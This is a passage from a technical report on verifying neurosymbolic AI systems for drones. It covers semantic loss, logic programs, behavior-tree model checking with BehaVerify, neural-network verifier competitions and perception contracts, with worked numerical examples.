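| No | No | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes |
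| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No |

The probability of a constraint α is the sum over every assignment y that satisfies it:

P(α) = Σ P(y), over all y that satisfy α

Here the sum P(α) is 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.52, so the semantic loss, −ln P(α), is about 0.65. If training lowers the south probability to 0.1, P(α) rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to about 0.08. *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) treats this kind of sum as the general form of neurosymbolic inference. Each term multiplies a logical value (here 1 for allowed and 0 for forbidden) by a degree of belief, and many designs based on probabilistic or fuzzy logic fit this form.

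The constraint contains no information about where the truck is. Lowering the south probability by 0.01 removes 0.008 of forbidden probability, while the same change to the north probability removes only 0.006. The semantic loss therefore lowers the less confident output faster, even if the truck is at the south crossing. A network could also reduce this loss to zero by never reporting the truck. Engineers therefore use it alongside the ordinary loss.

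Exact computation becomes hard as the number of symbols grows, because n yes-or-no symbols have 2ⁿ assignments. Twenty symbols have about a million, and a hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. For arbitrary constraints the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. Nobody knows a fast general method for counting them.

Some constraints have a structure that makes the sum short. "At most one of these 100 detections is the red truck" allows only 101 assignments. More generally, software can compile a constraint into a circuit of AND and OR gates and then compute its probability by multiplying at the ANDs and adding at the ORs. For the two crossings, one circuit is "not north, with south either way, or north and not south", which gives

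0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6) + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

Multiplying is valid because the inputs of each AND involve different symbols, and adding is valid because no two branches of an OR can be true together. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) shows that the computing time is then proportional to the size of the circuit. For some constraints, though, the circuit grows exponentially.

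A second difficulty is that the calculation above treats outputs as independent, which is wrong for a network that produces them in sequence, as language models do. The probability that the tenth word is "truck" depends on every possible choice of the first nine words, so even this one probability is #P-hard to compute. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that acknowledges ANSR funding, addressed this problem in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*.

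Their method measures the constraint only in the neighbourhood of one sample:

1. The network generates a complete output, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid.
2. Software changes one position at a time to each alternative value, and the network scores every variant.
3. The scores give a probability for each value at each position, with all the other positions held fixed.
4. The software treats these probabilities as independent and feeds them through the circuit to get the loss.

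Ahmed and colleagues tested this on Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells and on finding the cheapest path across pictures of terrain from the video game Warcraft II. They compared networks that produce all outputs at once with networks that produce them in sequence:

| Network | Sudoku solved | Warcraft path valid | Warcraft path cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 16.8% | 56.9% | 55.0% |
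| All at once, with semantic loss | 22.1% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| In sequence | 22.4% | 76.6% | 62.0% |
| In sequence, with the new loss | 28.2% | 79.0% | 66.0% |

The constraint helped in every comparison, but switching to a sequential network raised the share of valid paths by almost 20 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the new loss. The best network still produced an invalid path on 21% of the maps, so a system that uses a constraint this way still needs to check paths in flight.

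A third experiment shows that enforcing a constraint perfectly may not be enough either. Ahmed and colleagues used a list of offensive words to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. They took an existing method, which fine-tunes the model on its own non-toxic text, and added a loss that penalizes any listed word. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts was 34% for the original GPT-2, 14% for the existing method and 10% with the added loss. Forbidding the listed words in the original GPT-2 reduced the share only to 28%. Its output never contained a listed word but was still sometimes toxic, because a word list is a poor definition of toxicity.

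Enforcing the rule at the output makes more sense for the red truck, where the rule does capture what the operator means. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) builds the constraint into the network's last layer, so that forbidden outputs get zero probability. In the truck example, this could mean dividing the three allowed probabilities by 0.52, which gives 15% for neither crossing, 62% for north and 23% for south. The system then never reports both crossings, although it may still report the wrong one. The paper acknowledges a different DARPA program, Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance, so it should not count as an ANSR result.

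ANSR has also supported research on probabilistic circuits, which use sums and products to represent a probability distribution. Researchers design them so that software can answer many questions about the distribution exactly, which avoids the difficulty that made Ahmed and colleagues use an approximation. *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) and *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) acknowledge the same ANSR award as the UCLA paper, and two contributors to *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) acknowledge the program.

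### Differentiable logic programs

A logic program derives new facts from given facts by applying rules. In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies some of the given facts, along with their probabilities. The probability of the final answer is a function of these probabilities, so training can trace an error in the answer back to the network's weights. People therefore only have to label the final answers.

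The trouble is that a fact can have an enormous number of proofs. Scallop, a programming language that researchers introduced in 2021, can limit the work by keeping only the k most probable proofs of each fact as the derivation proceeds. Suppose a drone has to judge whether a truck could have driven from a square to a depot, and a network estimates the probability that each street is open. There are three routes of two streets each, with no street in common:

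- Route 1: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- Route 2: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- Route 3: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The exact probability that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.28 × 0.58 × 0.94, or about 0.85. With k = 2, Scallop drops route 3 and gets 0.84. With k = 1, it gets 0.72. A dropped proof also provides no training signal, so with k = 2 the network learns nothing from this example about the streets on route 3.

If the rules contain no negation, dropping proofs can only lower the estimate. This is cautious for a fact like "the route is open", where an underestimate may just delay the drone, but not for "a person is below", where it makes the drone less careful than it should be.

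A differentiable logic program guarantees that the answer follows from the facts, but the facts can have the wrong meanings. For example, a rule might tell the drone to slow down for a pedestrian or a cyclist, while the training labels record only whether it should have slowed down. A network that always swaps pedestrians and cyclists still gets every answer right. If engineers then add a rule to stay above 30 metres over pedestrians, the drone will apply it to cyclists and fly low over pedestrians. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) lists it among the known problems of training a network through a fixed program.

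Speed is another problem, because training repeats the reasoning for many examples. In *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024) note that even the best solvers run on ordinary processors. Their method translates logic programs into graph neural networks so that the reasoning can run on graphics processors, as the learning does. Some work in this area that bears on assurance comes from outside ANSR. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), for example, came out of an internal research program at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

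### Code written by a language model

Engineers can have a language model write a program for each request instead of writing the rules themselves. Ordinary software then runs the program. For "find the trucks within 50 metres of the bridge", the program might call a neural truck detector, compute each truck's distance from the bridge and discard those more than 50 metres away. An engineer can read the program and inspect every distance. But the language model might have written it to measure from the middle of the bridge when the operator meant the nearest edge, and running the program correctly would not reveal that mistake.

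SRI's *Foundation Models* page notes that language models can write code, plans and logical specifications but still produce incorrect results. It describes work that pairs a language model with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. In this kind of loop, called counterexample-guided synthesis, the model proposes a solution, the solver searches for a case that breaks the specification, and any such case goes back to the model as a correction. The solver can catch the bridge mistake only if the specification already states where to measure from. SRI lists this work beside ANSR, but that doesn't establish that ANSR funded it.

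### Policies that take a task automaton as input

Many missions require events to happen in a certain order. An example is photographing the depot and then the bridge without ever entering the hospital's airspace. A deterministic finite automaton is a flow chart for such a task. The automaton for this example begins in a start state, moves to a second state on the symbol "depot", and moves from there to an accepting state on "bridge". The symbol "hospital" moves it from either of the first two states to a rejecting state, which it cannot leave.

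At the University of California, Berkeley, and Nissan's Advanced Technology Center, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that take automata as an input. An operator can then assign a new task without retraining the policy. They acknowledge funding from both ANSR and Assured Autonomy. After each action, the system goes through four steps:

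1. A labelling function turns the new situation into a symbol, such as "depot".
2. Each automaton follows the arrow for that symbol. Software makes the state it reaches the new start state and simplifies the automaton, so that it describes only the rest of the task.
3. A graph neural network, the encoder, turns the remaining automata into a list of 32 numbers called an embedding.
4. The policy network chooses the next action from the embedding and the current observation.

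An operator can give the policy several automata at once, and the policy has to satisfy all of them. Merging them into a single automaton would multiply their states, so five automata with ten states each could become one with 100,000 states. Yalcinkaya and colleagues feed the automata to the encoder separately, which needs only 50 states in total.

Learning is difficult because the policy gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task, −1 for reaching a rejecting state and nothing otherwise. Yalcinkaya and colleagues therefore trained the encoder first, in a dummy world where choosing a symbol causes the event it stands for. They generated training tasks as random chains of "reach this while avoiding that" steps, then rewired some of the arrows between states. After this training, they froze the encoder and trained the policy.

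One test world was a 7 × 7 grid with letters on some squares. Policies with a frozen pretrained encoder completed more than 95% of random tasks on average, while those without pretraining barely learned. A policy trained only on single-stage tasks, with up to five at once, still completed about 90% of tasks from the full range. The method also avoids a weakness of planners that choose one subgoal at a time. When told to visit orange and then green, such a planner goes to the nearest orange square even if another orange square is much closer to green.

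These results concern performance and generalization. The automaton makes the task unambiguous, but nothing in the design stops the policy from flying the drone over the hospital. If that happens, the automaton only records the failure by moving to its rejecting state. The record depends on the labelling function, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues assume is given, an assumption they list as a limitation. If the perception system misidentifies an office block as the depot, the automaton advances and the drone heads for the bridge without having photographed the depot.

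The embedding could introduce another error. If "avoid the hospital" and "avoid the school" produced the same 32 numbers, the policy could not tell them apart. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, again with ANSR support, developed a way to rule this out. They define a distance between two automata A and B:

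d(A, B) = max over symbols a of [ |R(A, a) − R(B, a)| + γ·d(A′, B′) ]

R is the reward the symbol brings, A′ and B′ are the automata after that symbol, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later differences less weight. The distance is zero exactly when A and B describe the same task. Training adjusts the encoder until the distances between its embeddings satisfy this equation. Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that an encoder that fully optimizes their training objective gives two automata the same embedding only if they describe the same task. The best policy that uses embeddings is then as good as the best policy that uses the automata directly.

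The proof assumes that the encoder is large enough and that training reaches the optimum, which it usually does but isn't guaranteed to do. As a check, the researchers sampled automata with up to 20 states, twice the maximum in training, and found no two different tasks with the same embedding. They also prove that a suitable algorithm will learn a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of poor steps. That limit depends on the number of possible automata, which grows exponentially with the number of states, so the result offers little reassurance for large tasks. "Provably correct" in the title refers only to how the network encodes the task, not to how the drone flies.

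### Logical rules above neural perception

In the remaining design, neural networks describe the scene, and explicit rules or a planner make the decisions. NEUSIS, a drone search system, has this general structure.

*Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) describes ProMis, a hybrid system whose rules handle uncertainty. The work comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt, TU Eindhoven and Honda's European research institute, none of which are on DARPA's list of ANSR teams. ProMis computes the probability that each location satisfies the flight rules. It estimates map errors by repeatedly shifting and distorting the map and remeasuring the distances. Neural networks supply facts that a map can't, such as whether something at the location has changed. A language model can also translate an operator's instructions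 into rules.

One sample rule allows a location if nothing there has changed and the nearest building is more than 50 metres away. Suppose the estimated distance is 60 metres with a standard deviation of 10, and the network gives a 15% probability of change. If the distance follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 50 metres with a probability of 0.84, so the rule holds with a probability of 0.84 × 0.85, or about 0.71. Multiplying the probabilities for each location on a route doesn't give the probability that the whole route is legal, because one misplaced building on the map affects every location around it.

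In *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026) put all of a simulated drone's decisions in a logic program. ANSR does not appear to have funded the work. The paper lists no funder, and the researchers' organizations (the University of Texas at Dallas, Ohio University and the company Sybor-Tech) are not on DARPA's list of teams.

Their language, s(CASP), is a form of answer set programming, which is logic programming with defaults and exceptions. Most tools for answer set programming begin by copying each rule for every combination of objects. A rule with four variables in a scene with 100 objects has 100 million copies. s(CASP) is goal-directed, meaning it starts from a question, such as which action to take next, and works backwards through only the relevant rules.

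The program's two main kinds of rules are "suggest" rules, which propose actions that bring the drone closer to its goal, and "legal" rules, which determine which actions are possible and permitted. The drone takes an action that is both suggested and legal. If no rule suggests an action, the program picks any legal one, which may be pointless. Other rules break a task such as inspecting a building into finding its location, flying there and taking a picture. An operator can change a rule or add a new task without retraining anything.

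Exceptions rely on a convention called negation as failure, under which "not X" holds whenever the program can't prove X. The program lets the drone spray a garden bed unless it can prove that something obstructs the bed, that a person is too close or that the drone has already sprayed there. This saves the program from having to prove that each problem is absent, but it is dangerous when perception is unreliable. If the camera misses a person beside the bed, the program can't prove that anyone is there and allows spraying.

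Every decision comes with a justification tree showing which rules and facts led to it. After an accident, an investigator could see that the drone sprayed because it had no proof of a person nearby, and would know to look for a fault in perception.

Readable rules can also contain mistakes. To illustrate the language, Kimbrell and colleagues define an unsafe location as one that is on fire and in a no-fly zone. In this syntax a comma means "and", so a burning building outside a no-fly zone does not count as unsafe. They probably meant "or". The mistake does not appear to have affected their tests, but a system that follows this rule perfectly could fly into a fire. The example also gives some support for explicit rules, because a reader can find the error in seconds.

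Kimbrell and colleagues tested the drone in a detailed simulation of a city. It completed five tasks: identifying objects, finding debris on a building, finding vehicles in a no-driving zone, spraying garden beds and delivering a package. Each decision took about 1.3 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel about 18 metres. The researchers acknowledge that this may be too slow for fast-moving hazards.

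They also tested navigation, the choice of interactions and the legality rules separately, in ten scenarios each, and found no errors. If the scenarios were a random sample, ten successes out of ten would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The tests did not include a neural controller for comparison.

The guarantee of correctness that Kimbrell and colleagues describe for the drone's plans holds only if the rules and the facts are correct. Their experiments took the facts directly from the simulator, with no perception errors, so they show that the logic can run a mission but don't test what happens when a neural network supplies the facts.

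### TrinityNS

In the s(CASP) drone, information passes from the camera to the rules, so the rules are never applied to a person the camera misses. In its ANSR project, SRI tries to make information flow in the other direction as well. SRI describes the system, which it calls TrinityNS and has also called TrinityAI, as a combination of foundation models, logic programming and generative AI that handles several kinds of data. It names Susmit Jha, one of its technical directors, as the principal investigator. The approach draws on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong.

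In lecture slides, Jha presents a hybrid design with three layers. A neural layer recognizes objects, a symbolic layer applies logic programming, and a layer of large multimodal models (networks that process images as well as text) connects the two. The inputs include sensor data, background knowledge and the mission's specifications, and loops across the layers are supposed to stabilize the result. For instance, if a pedestrian walked behind a van, such a system could predict that she was still there and check the camera images for signs of her.

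The slides compare TrinityAI with ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, when part of the view is hidden. Bicycles made up about 1% of the objects:

| Occlusion | ResNet, all objects | TrinityAI, all objects | ResNet, bicycles | TrinityAI, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 95.5% | 57.2% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 12.5% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 79.2% | 93.1% | 2.4% | 31.4% |

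TrinityAI lost much less accuracy than ResNet, which is evidence that it handles partly hidden objects better. But both systems did badly on bicycles at 50% occlusion, which the overall figures don't show. Even TrinityAI was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. It is also unclear whether the symbolic layer helped, because the comparison does not include a version without it. TrinityAI's neural layer uses generative classifiers, which model what each kind of object looks like and choose the kind that best explains the image. These classifiers might handle partly hidden objects better on their own.

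## How can a system with neural and symbolic parts be verified?

SRI's accuracy figures for TrinityAI describe one set of test images. A proof can cover every case in a set, including cases nobody has tried, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the system. DARPA asked ANSR's assurance teams for a pipeline that turns a hybrid system into such a model and checks it against the mission's specifications. In outline, engineers have to:

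1. Write the specification, such as "the drone never enters the hospital's airspace".
2. Build a model of the hybrid system that a proof tool can analyse.
3. Bound what the neural networks can output.
4. Prove that the whole system meets the specification as long as the networks stay within those bounds.
5. Record the remaining assumptions in an assurance case, with evidence for each.

Vanderbilt University, one of the ANSR teams, has applied much of this process to behavior trees. A behavior tree is a structure of conditions and actions that software evaluates repeatedly to select what a robot does next.

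### From a behavior tree to a model

Serbinowska and Johnson (2022) introduced BehaVerify, a tool that translated behavior trees written with a Python library into input for nuXmv, an existing proof tool. In *BehaVerify*, Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) present a much fuller version of the tool and illustrate it with a drone that flies to a series of goals on a 20 × 20 grid.

The root of the drone's tree is a selector, a node that tries its children in order until one succeeds or reports that it is still running. The selector has two children:

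- **A sequence**, which runs its own children in order and stops if one fails or is still running. It contains a check ("has the drone reached its goal?") and an action ("request a new goal").
- **An action** that picks north, south, east or west.

A tick is one evaluation of the tree. Suppose the drone and its goal are both at (0, 0). The check succeeds, the drone requests a new goal, and the tick ends. The environment then supplies a goal, say (2, 3). On the next tick the check fails, so the sequence fails and the selector runs its second child, an action that picks north. The environment then moves the drone to (0, 1).

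BehaVerify represents the drone's situation mathematically by the values of a few variables, such as the positions of the drone and the goal. These two positions alone can be combined in 20⁴, or 160,000, ways. Each combination of values for all the variables is a state, and the tree and the environment determine which states can follow which. When several outcomes are possible, as with the choice of direction, the model includes all of them.

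nuXmv is a model checker, which means that it examines every state the system can reach. To prove that the drone never enters an obstacle, it starts with the set of initial states, adds every state that can follow, and repeats until no new states appear. If none of the states in the final set is inside an obstacle, the property holds. If one is, nuXmv returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads there. It stores sets of states as compact diagrams, so it doesn't have to list them individually.

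The same method can check properties that involve time, where exact wording matters. "The drone always eventually reaches its goal" is false for this tree, because a drone that picks directions freely might alternate between north and south forever. "The drone can always still reach its goal" is true, because from every state some series of choices leads there. Proving only the second property rules out dead ends but doesn't guarantee that the drone will arrive.

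A tick can involve many nodes, and the obvious model has a separate step for each node it visits. BehaVerify instead computes the result of the whole tick and treats it as one step, which Serbinowska and colleagues call fastforwarding. They tested both versions on artificial trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes per check. CTL and LTL are two standard languages for properties that involve time:

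| Nodes in the tree | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per node | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, one step per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s | 1.31 s | 35.49 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | Timeout |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | Timeout | 153.65 s | Timeout |

With fastforwarding, the number of states depends on the variables and the values they can take, so adding nodes alone does not increase it. A large tree with few variables can therefore be easier to check than a small tree with several variables that each take many values.

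The model also assumes that nodes return instantly and that the environment changes only between ticks. If a real tick takes 0.2 seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 2 metres during it, which the model ignores. Every variable in the published experiments also has a limited range. The limit matters because a tree that can store whole numbers of any size is as powerful as a general-purpose computer (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024, *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*), and no program can check every property of every such system.

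BehaVerify also found a mistake in a handwritten tree. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) had verified behavior trees using a different language, Fiacre. Serbinowska and colleagues recreated Ingrand's drone example as closely as they could, although the two tools define some nodes differently. They then checked whether the drone always lands when its battery is critical, and found that it doesn't. Some nodes in the tree remember which child was running and resume it on the next tick. If the battery gets low and then becomes critical, the tree can resume navigating without reaching the battery check, so the drone keeps flying.

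Serbinowska and colleagues say that Fiacre should in principle be able to find this flaw too, and that the flaw did not come up because the original specification left out the battery. They also rewrote the tree to keep its memory in ordinary variables, which cut the time to check a height limit from 87 seconds to half a second. Designing a controller with verification in mind can therefore make checking it much faster.

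### Adding neural networks to the tree

*Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to trees in which some nodes call a neural network. The network can determine whether a node succeeds or set a variable's value. In the paper's grid example, the network takes the positions of the drone and its target and outputs a direction or no movement.

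They represented the networks in two main ways. One reproduces the network's arithmetic inside the model, storing each weight as a number with a fixed number of binary digits. The other runs the network in advance on every possible input and replaces it with a table of the outputs. On a small grid, with a network of 300 neurons, nuXmv took about 153 seconds to prove that the drone avoids obstacles when it used the arithmetic, and 0.07 seconds when it used the table. The size of the network hardly affects the table method, because the model checker works only with the stored outputs.

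The main published results all use tables:

| Problem | Network inputs covered | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid, network with 100% training accuracy | 10,000 | Never enters an obstacle | Proved in 0.9 s |
| Same | 10,000 | Reaches every goal outside an obstacle | Proved in 9 s |
| 10 × 10 grid, network with 99.95% training accuracy | 10,000 | Never enters an obstacle | Proved in 1 s |
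| Same | 10,000 | Reaches every goal outside an obstacle | Counterexample in 33 s |
| Larger grid | 6.25 million | Never enters an obstacle | Proved in 29 s |
| Same | 6.25 million | Reaches every goal outside an obstacle | Stopped after an hour |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, small region | 16,524 | Gives the expected next advice | Proved in about 5 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, larger region | 456,775 | Gives the expected next advice | Stopped after 10 minutes |

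The counterexample in the fourth row shows why a network's accuracy on separate inputs is little evidence about a system whose outputs determine its next inputs. The two networks on the 10 × 10 grid had the same design, with one layer of 1,000 neurons. The less accurate one, at 99.95%, can have been wrong on only about five of the possible inputs in its training data. But in the counterexample, the drone reaches a square where the network's output makes no progress. The drone's position and goal then stay the same, so the network gets the same input again and repeats its mistake forever.

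The aircraft example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises the remote pilots of unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Serbinowska and colleagues used a simplified version with five networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advice determines which network the system uses next. They proved statements such as "after advising a strong left turn, it next advises a weak left turn". These statements hold only because the model is restricted to a small region, with the distance, angles and speeds close to certain values. The inputs are also whole numbers, so the proof doesn't cover a distance such as 99,980.5 feet.

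Serbinowska and colleagues also modelled two aircraft moving over time and proved that the distance between them, checked every six seconds, is never below 200 feet. Two aircraft flying head-on at 500 and 700 feet per second get 7,200 feet closer in that time, so a collision between checks could go undetected. They warn that this model can't support a claim that ACAS Xu is correct.

BehaVerify generates Python code from the same file as the model, which makes the drone less likely to run a different tree from the verified one. The researchers have run trees generated this way on real quadcopters and underwater vehicles. They compare the Python code with the model by testing, though, so the proof doesn't extend to the code. The table has a similar gap, because it records the network's outputs on the engineer's computer. A drone's processor may round numbers differently, so in a close case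 the network could output another direction.

### Bounding a network's outputs

A table can't list every image a camera might produce. Even a 10 × 10 pixel image in pure black and white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Neural-network verifiers avoid listing inputs by working with sets of them. An engineer sets a lower and an upper limit for each input value, and the verifier calculates the resulting limits layer by layer until it reaches the outputs.

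Consider a made-up network that converts an obstacle reading x, between 0 and 2, into a climb rate y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

The function max(0, ·), called ReLU, is common in real networks. The specification is that the drone never descends, so y must be at least 0. From the limits on x, the verifier calculates that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification. For y to be −1, a would have to be 0 while b is 1, which can't happen because both depend on the same x.

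Splitting the range solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y is between 0 and 1. If x is between 1 and 2, then a is between 1 and 2, b is between 0 and 1, and y is between 0 and 2. In both halves, y is at least 0, so the specification holds.

The verifier gets tighter limits if it keeps formulas as well as numbers. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, a equals x and b equals x − 1, so y is exactly 1. The best verifiers combine such formulas with splitting, often by treating a neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases. With n undecided neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so a verifier can run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

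An annual competition measures how well these tools work. In 2023, seven teams competed on 10 scored sets of problems (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest edition compared 13 tools on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 competition report lists ANSR among its funders, under a contract number that also appears in the 2026 BehaVerify paper, so BehaVerify was very probably ANSR work too.

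The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because participants propose the problems and vote on which to include. Nearly a third of the problems concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

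Verification time is still a serious limit for image classifiers, even those trained to be easy to verify. In one test of six such classifiers, with 10,000 images each, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether a small change to every colour value could change the label. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images, about 5% overall and 14% for the worst network.

These guarantees also reduce accuracy. One of the classifiers sorts small pictures, whose colour values range from 0 to 255, into ten categories. When its designers trained it for changes of up to 2 in these values, it labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable for 66%. When they trained the same design for changes of up to 8, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

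The sets of inputs are mostly tiny compared with what a drone encounters. One group of problems concerns a camera that moves slightly while looking at an object indoors. Its designers give the example of a 0.00001-metre movement, a distance that a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers in a millionth of a second. Some other problems cover every state of a control system within fixed limits, but describing those states takes only two to six numbers, while describing an image takes thousands.

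Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The worst tool gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug, and the winner gave one. A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the real number of errors may be higher. Many verifiers also treat numbers as exact, while the network runs with limited precision. If an output is very close to the limit, rounding can mean that the running network does not match the proof.

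The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Engineers who rely on a verifier built this way for a safety claim would still want to be able to check its answers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for each verifier to produce a proof that other software can check.

### Perception contracts

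In the grid examples, the software has the drone's exact position. A real drone has to estimate its position from its sensors, and REVEL's safety proof failed in the earlier example when perception gave a distance of 8 metres and the true distance was 5. DARPA's Phase 1 plan had the same gap, because it called for a demonstration of assured manoeuvres "while assuming perfect perception".

A perception contract replaces this assumption with a stated bound on perception errors. Suppose it promises that the estimated distance to the keep-out zone is never more than e metres above the true distance. As in the REVEL example, wind can push the drone up to 1 metre closer each second, and the drone must stay at least 2 metres away. If it advances by v metres, then:

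true distance afterwards ≥ estimated distance − e − v − 1

The right-hand side is at least 2 if

v ≤ estimated distance − e − 3

With perfect perception (e = 0) and an estimate of 8 metres, the planner may advance by up to 5 metres. With a contract of e = 3, it may advance by only 2 metres. If the true distance is 5 metres, the drone then ends up at least 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 metres away, as required. A larger error bound is easier for the perception system to meet but makes the drone slower and may keep it out of narrow streets.

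The engineer can now prove separately that the planner is safe whenever the contract holds and that the perception system satisfies the contract. Serbinowska and colleagues suggest a similar division as future work for behavior trees. A neural-network verifier would prove that certain inputs always lead to certain outputs, and the model checker would use those facts in place of the network. This could allow much larger networks, since nobody would have to build a table.

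Verification can also cover the network and the reasoner together. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) verify robustness to small input changes for systems in which a network extracts symbols and a probabilistic reasoner uses them to answer a query. Robustness does not guarantee a correct answer, because the network may have misread the original image, for example by mistaking a person for a parked car.

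The hard part is proving that a camera system satisfies its contract. For example, the contract might require the network to output "pedestrian" whenever a pedestrian is visible. Verifying this would require specifying, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows a pedestrian. Nobody can write that specification, and if engineers had one, they could use it to detect pedestrians instead of the network.

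Adding detail to the specification does not solve the problem. A specification based on the outline of a standing person would leave out someone in a wheelchair or under an umbrella, and one based on faces would miss people seen from above. Whether the symbol is right depends on what is in the street, but the verifier has only the image, and a person and a shop-window dummy can produce the same pixels.

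Engineers therefore usually verify a much narrower property. They take an image that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that small changes to its pixels don't alter the network's label. For a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, changing each of its 3,072 values by up to 2 steps produces about 10²¹⁴⁷ different pictures, all of which look like the original. The proof doesn't cover a picture of the same pedestrian slightly further along the pavement.

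An image generator can widen the set of pictures that a proof covers. One group of problems in the 2026 competition uses a generator that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, while other inputs vary the surroundings. The verifier then works with five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and the proof covers every picture the generator can draw within the chosen limits. Engineers have to test separately whether real cameras record similar pictures.

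Testing can't confirm that a network never makes a particular error, so in practice the contract for a camera will often limit the probability of the error, for example "the network misses a visible pedestrian in no more than one frame in a thousand". A proof about a flight also depends on how the misses are spread over time, which this limit doesn't specify.

### When errors come in runs

Suppose a five-minute flight has 3,000 camera frames with a pedestrian in view, and the network misses the pedestrian in each frame with a probability of 0.001. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least one during the flight is

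1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A 95% chance of a miss sounds alarming, but a single miss may be harmless. At ten frames per second, it lasts a tenth of a second, and the planner can remember where the pedestrian was. Suppose danger arises only after five consecutive misses. A particular run of five frames is all misses with a probability of 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. There are 2,996 places where such a run could start, so the risk for the whole flight is at most

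2,996 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

This is about 3 in a trillion, and an engineer might conclude that the drone is extremely safe.

But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If the network misses a pedestrian because of an umbrella, the umbrella will still be there a tenth of a second later. As an extreme case, suppose misses come in blocks, so that the network either misses all five frames in a block or none of them. The flight has 600 blocks, and each is a miss with a probability of 0.001. The probability of at least one dangerous block is

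1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The risk has risen from 3 in a trillion to 45%, but the network still misses one frame in a thousand on average, so a test that measures only its accuracy per frame can't distinguish the two cases.

Real errors will probably fall between these extremes, but even a little correlation is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose 99% of misses are independent and 1% come in blocks of five. The probability of a missed block is then about 0.00001, so the risk over 600 blocks is about 0.6%, some two billion times the estimate based on independence.

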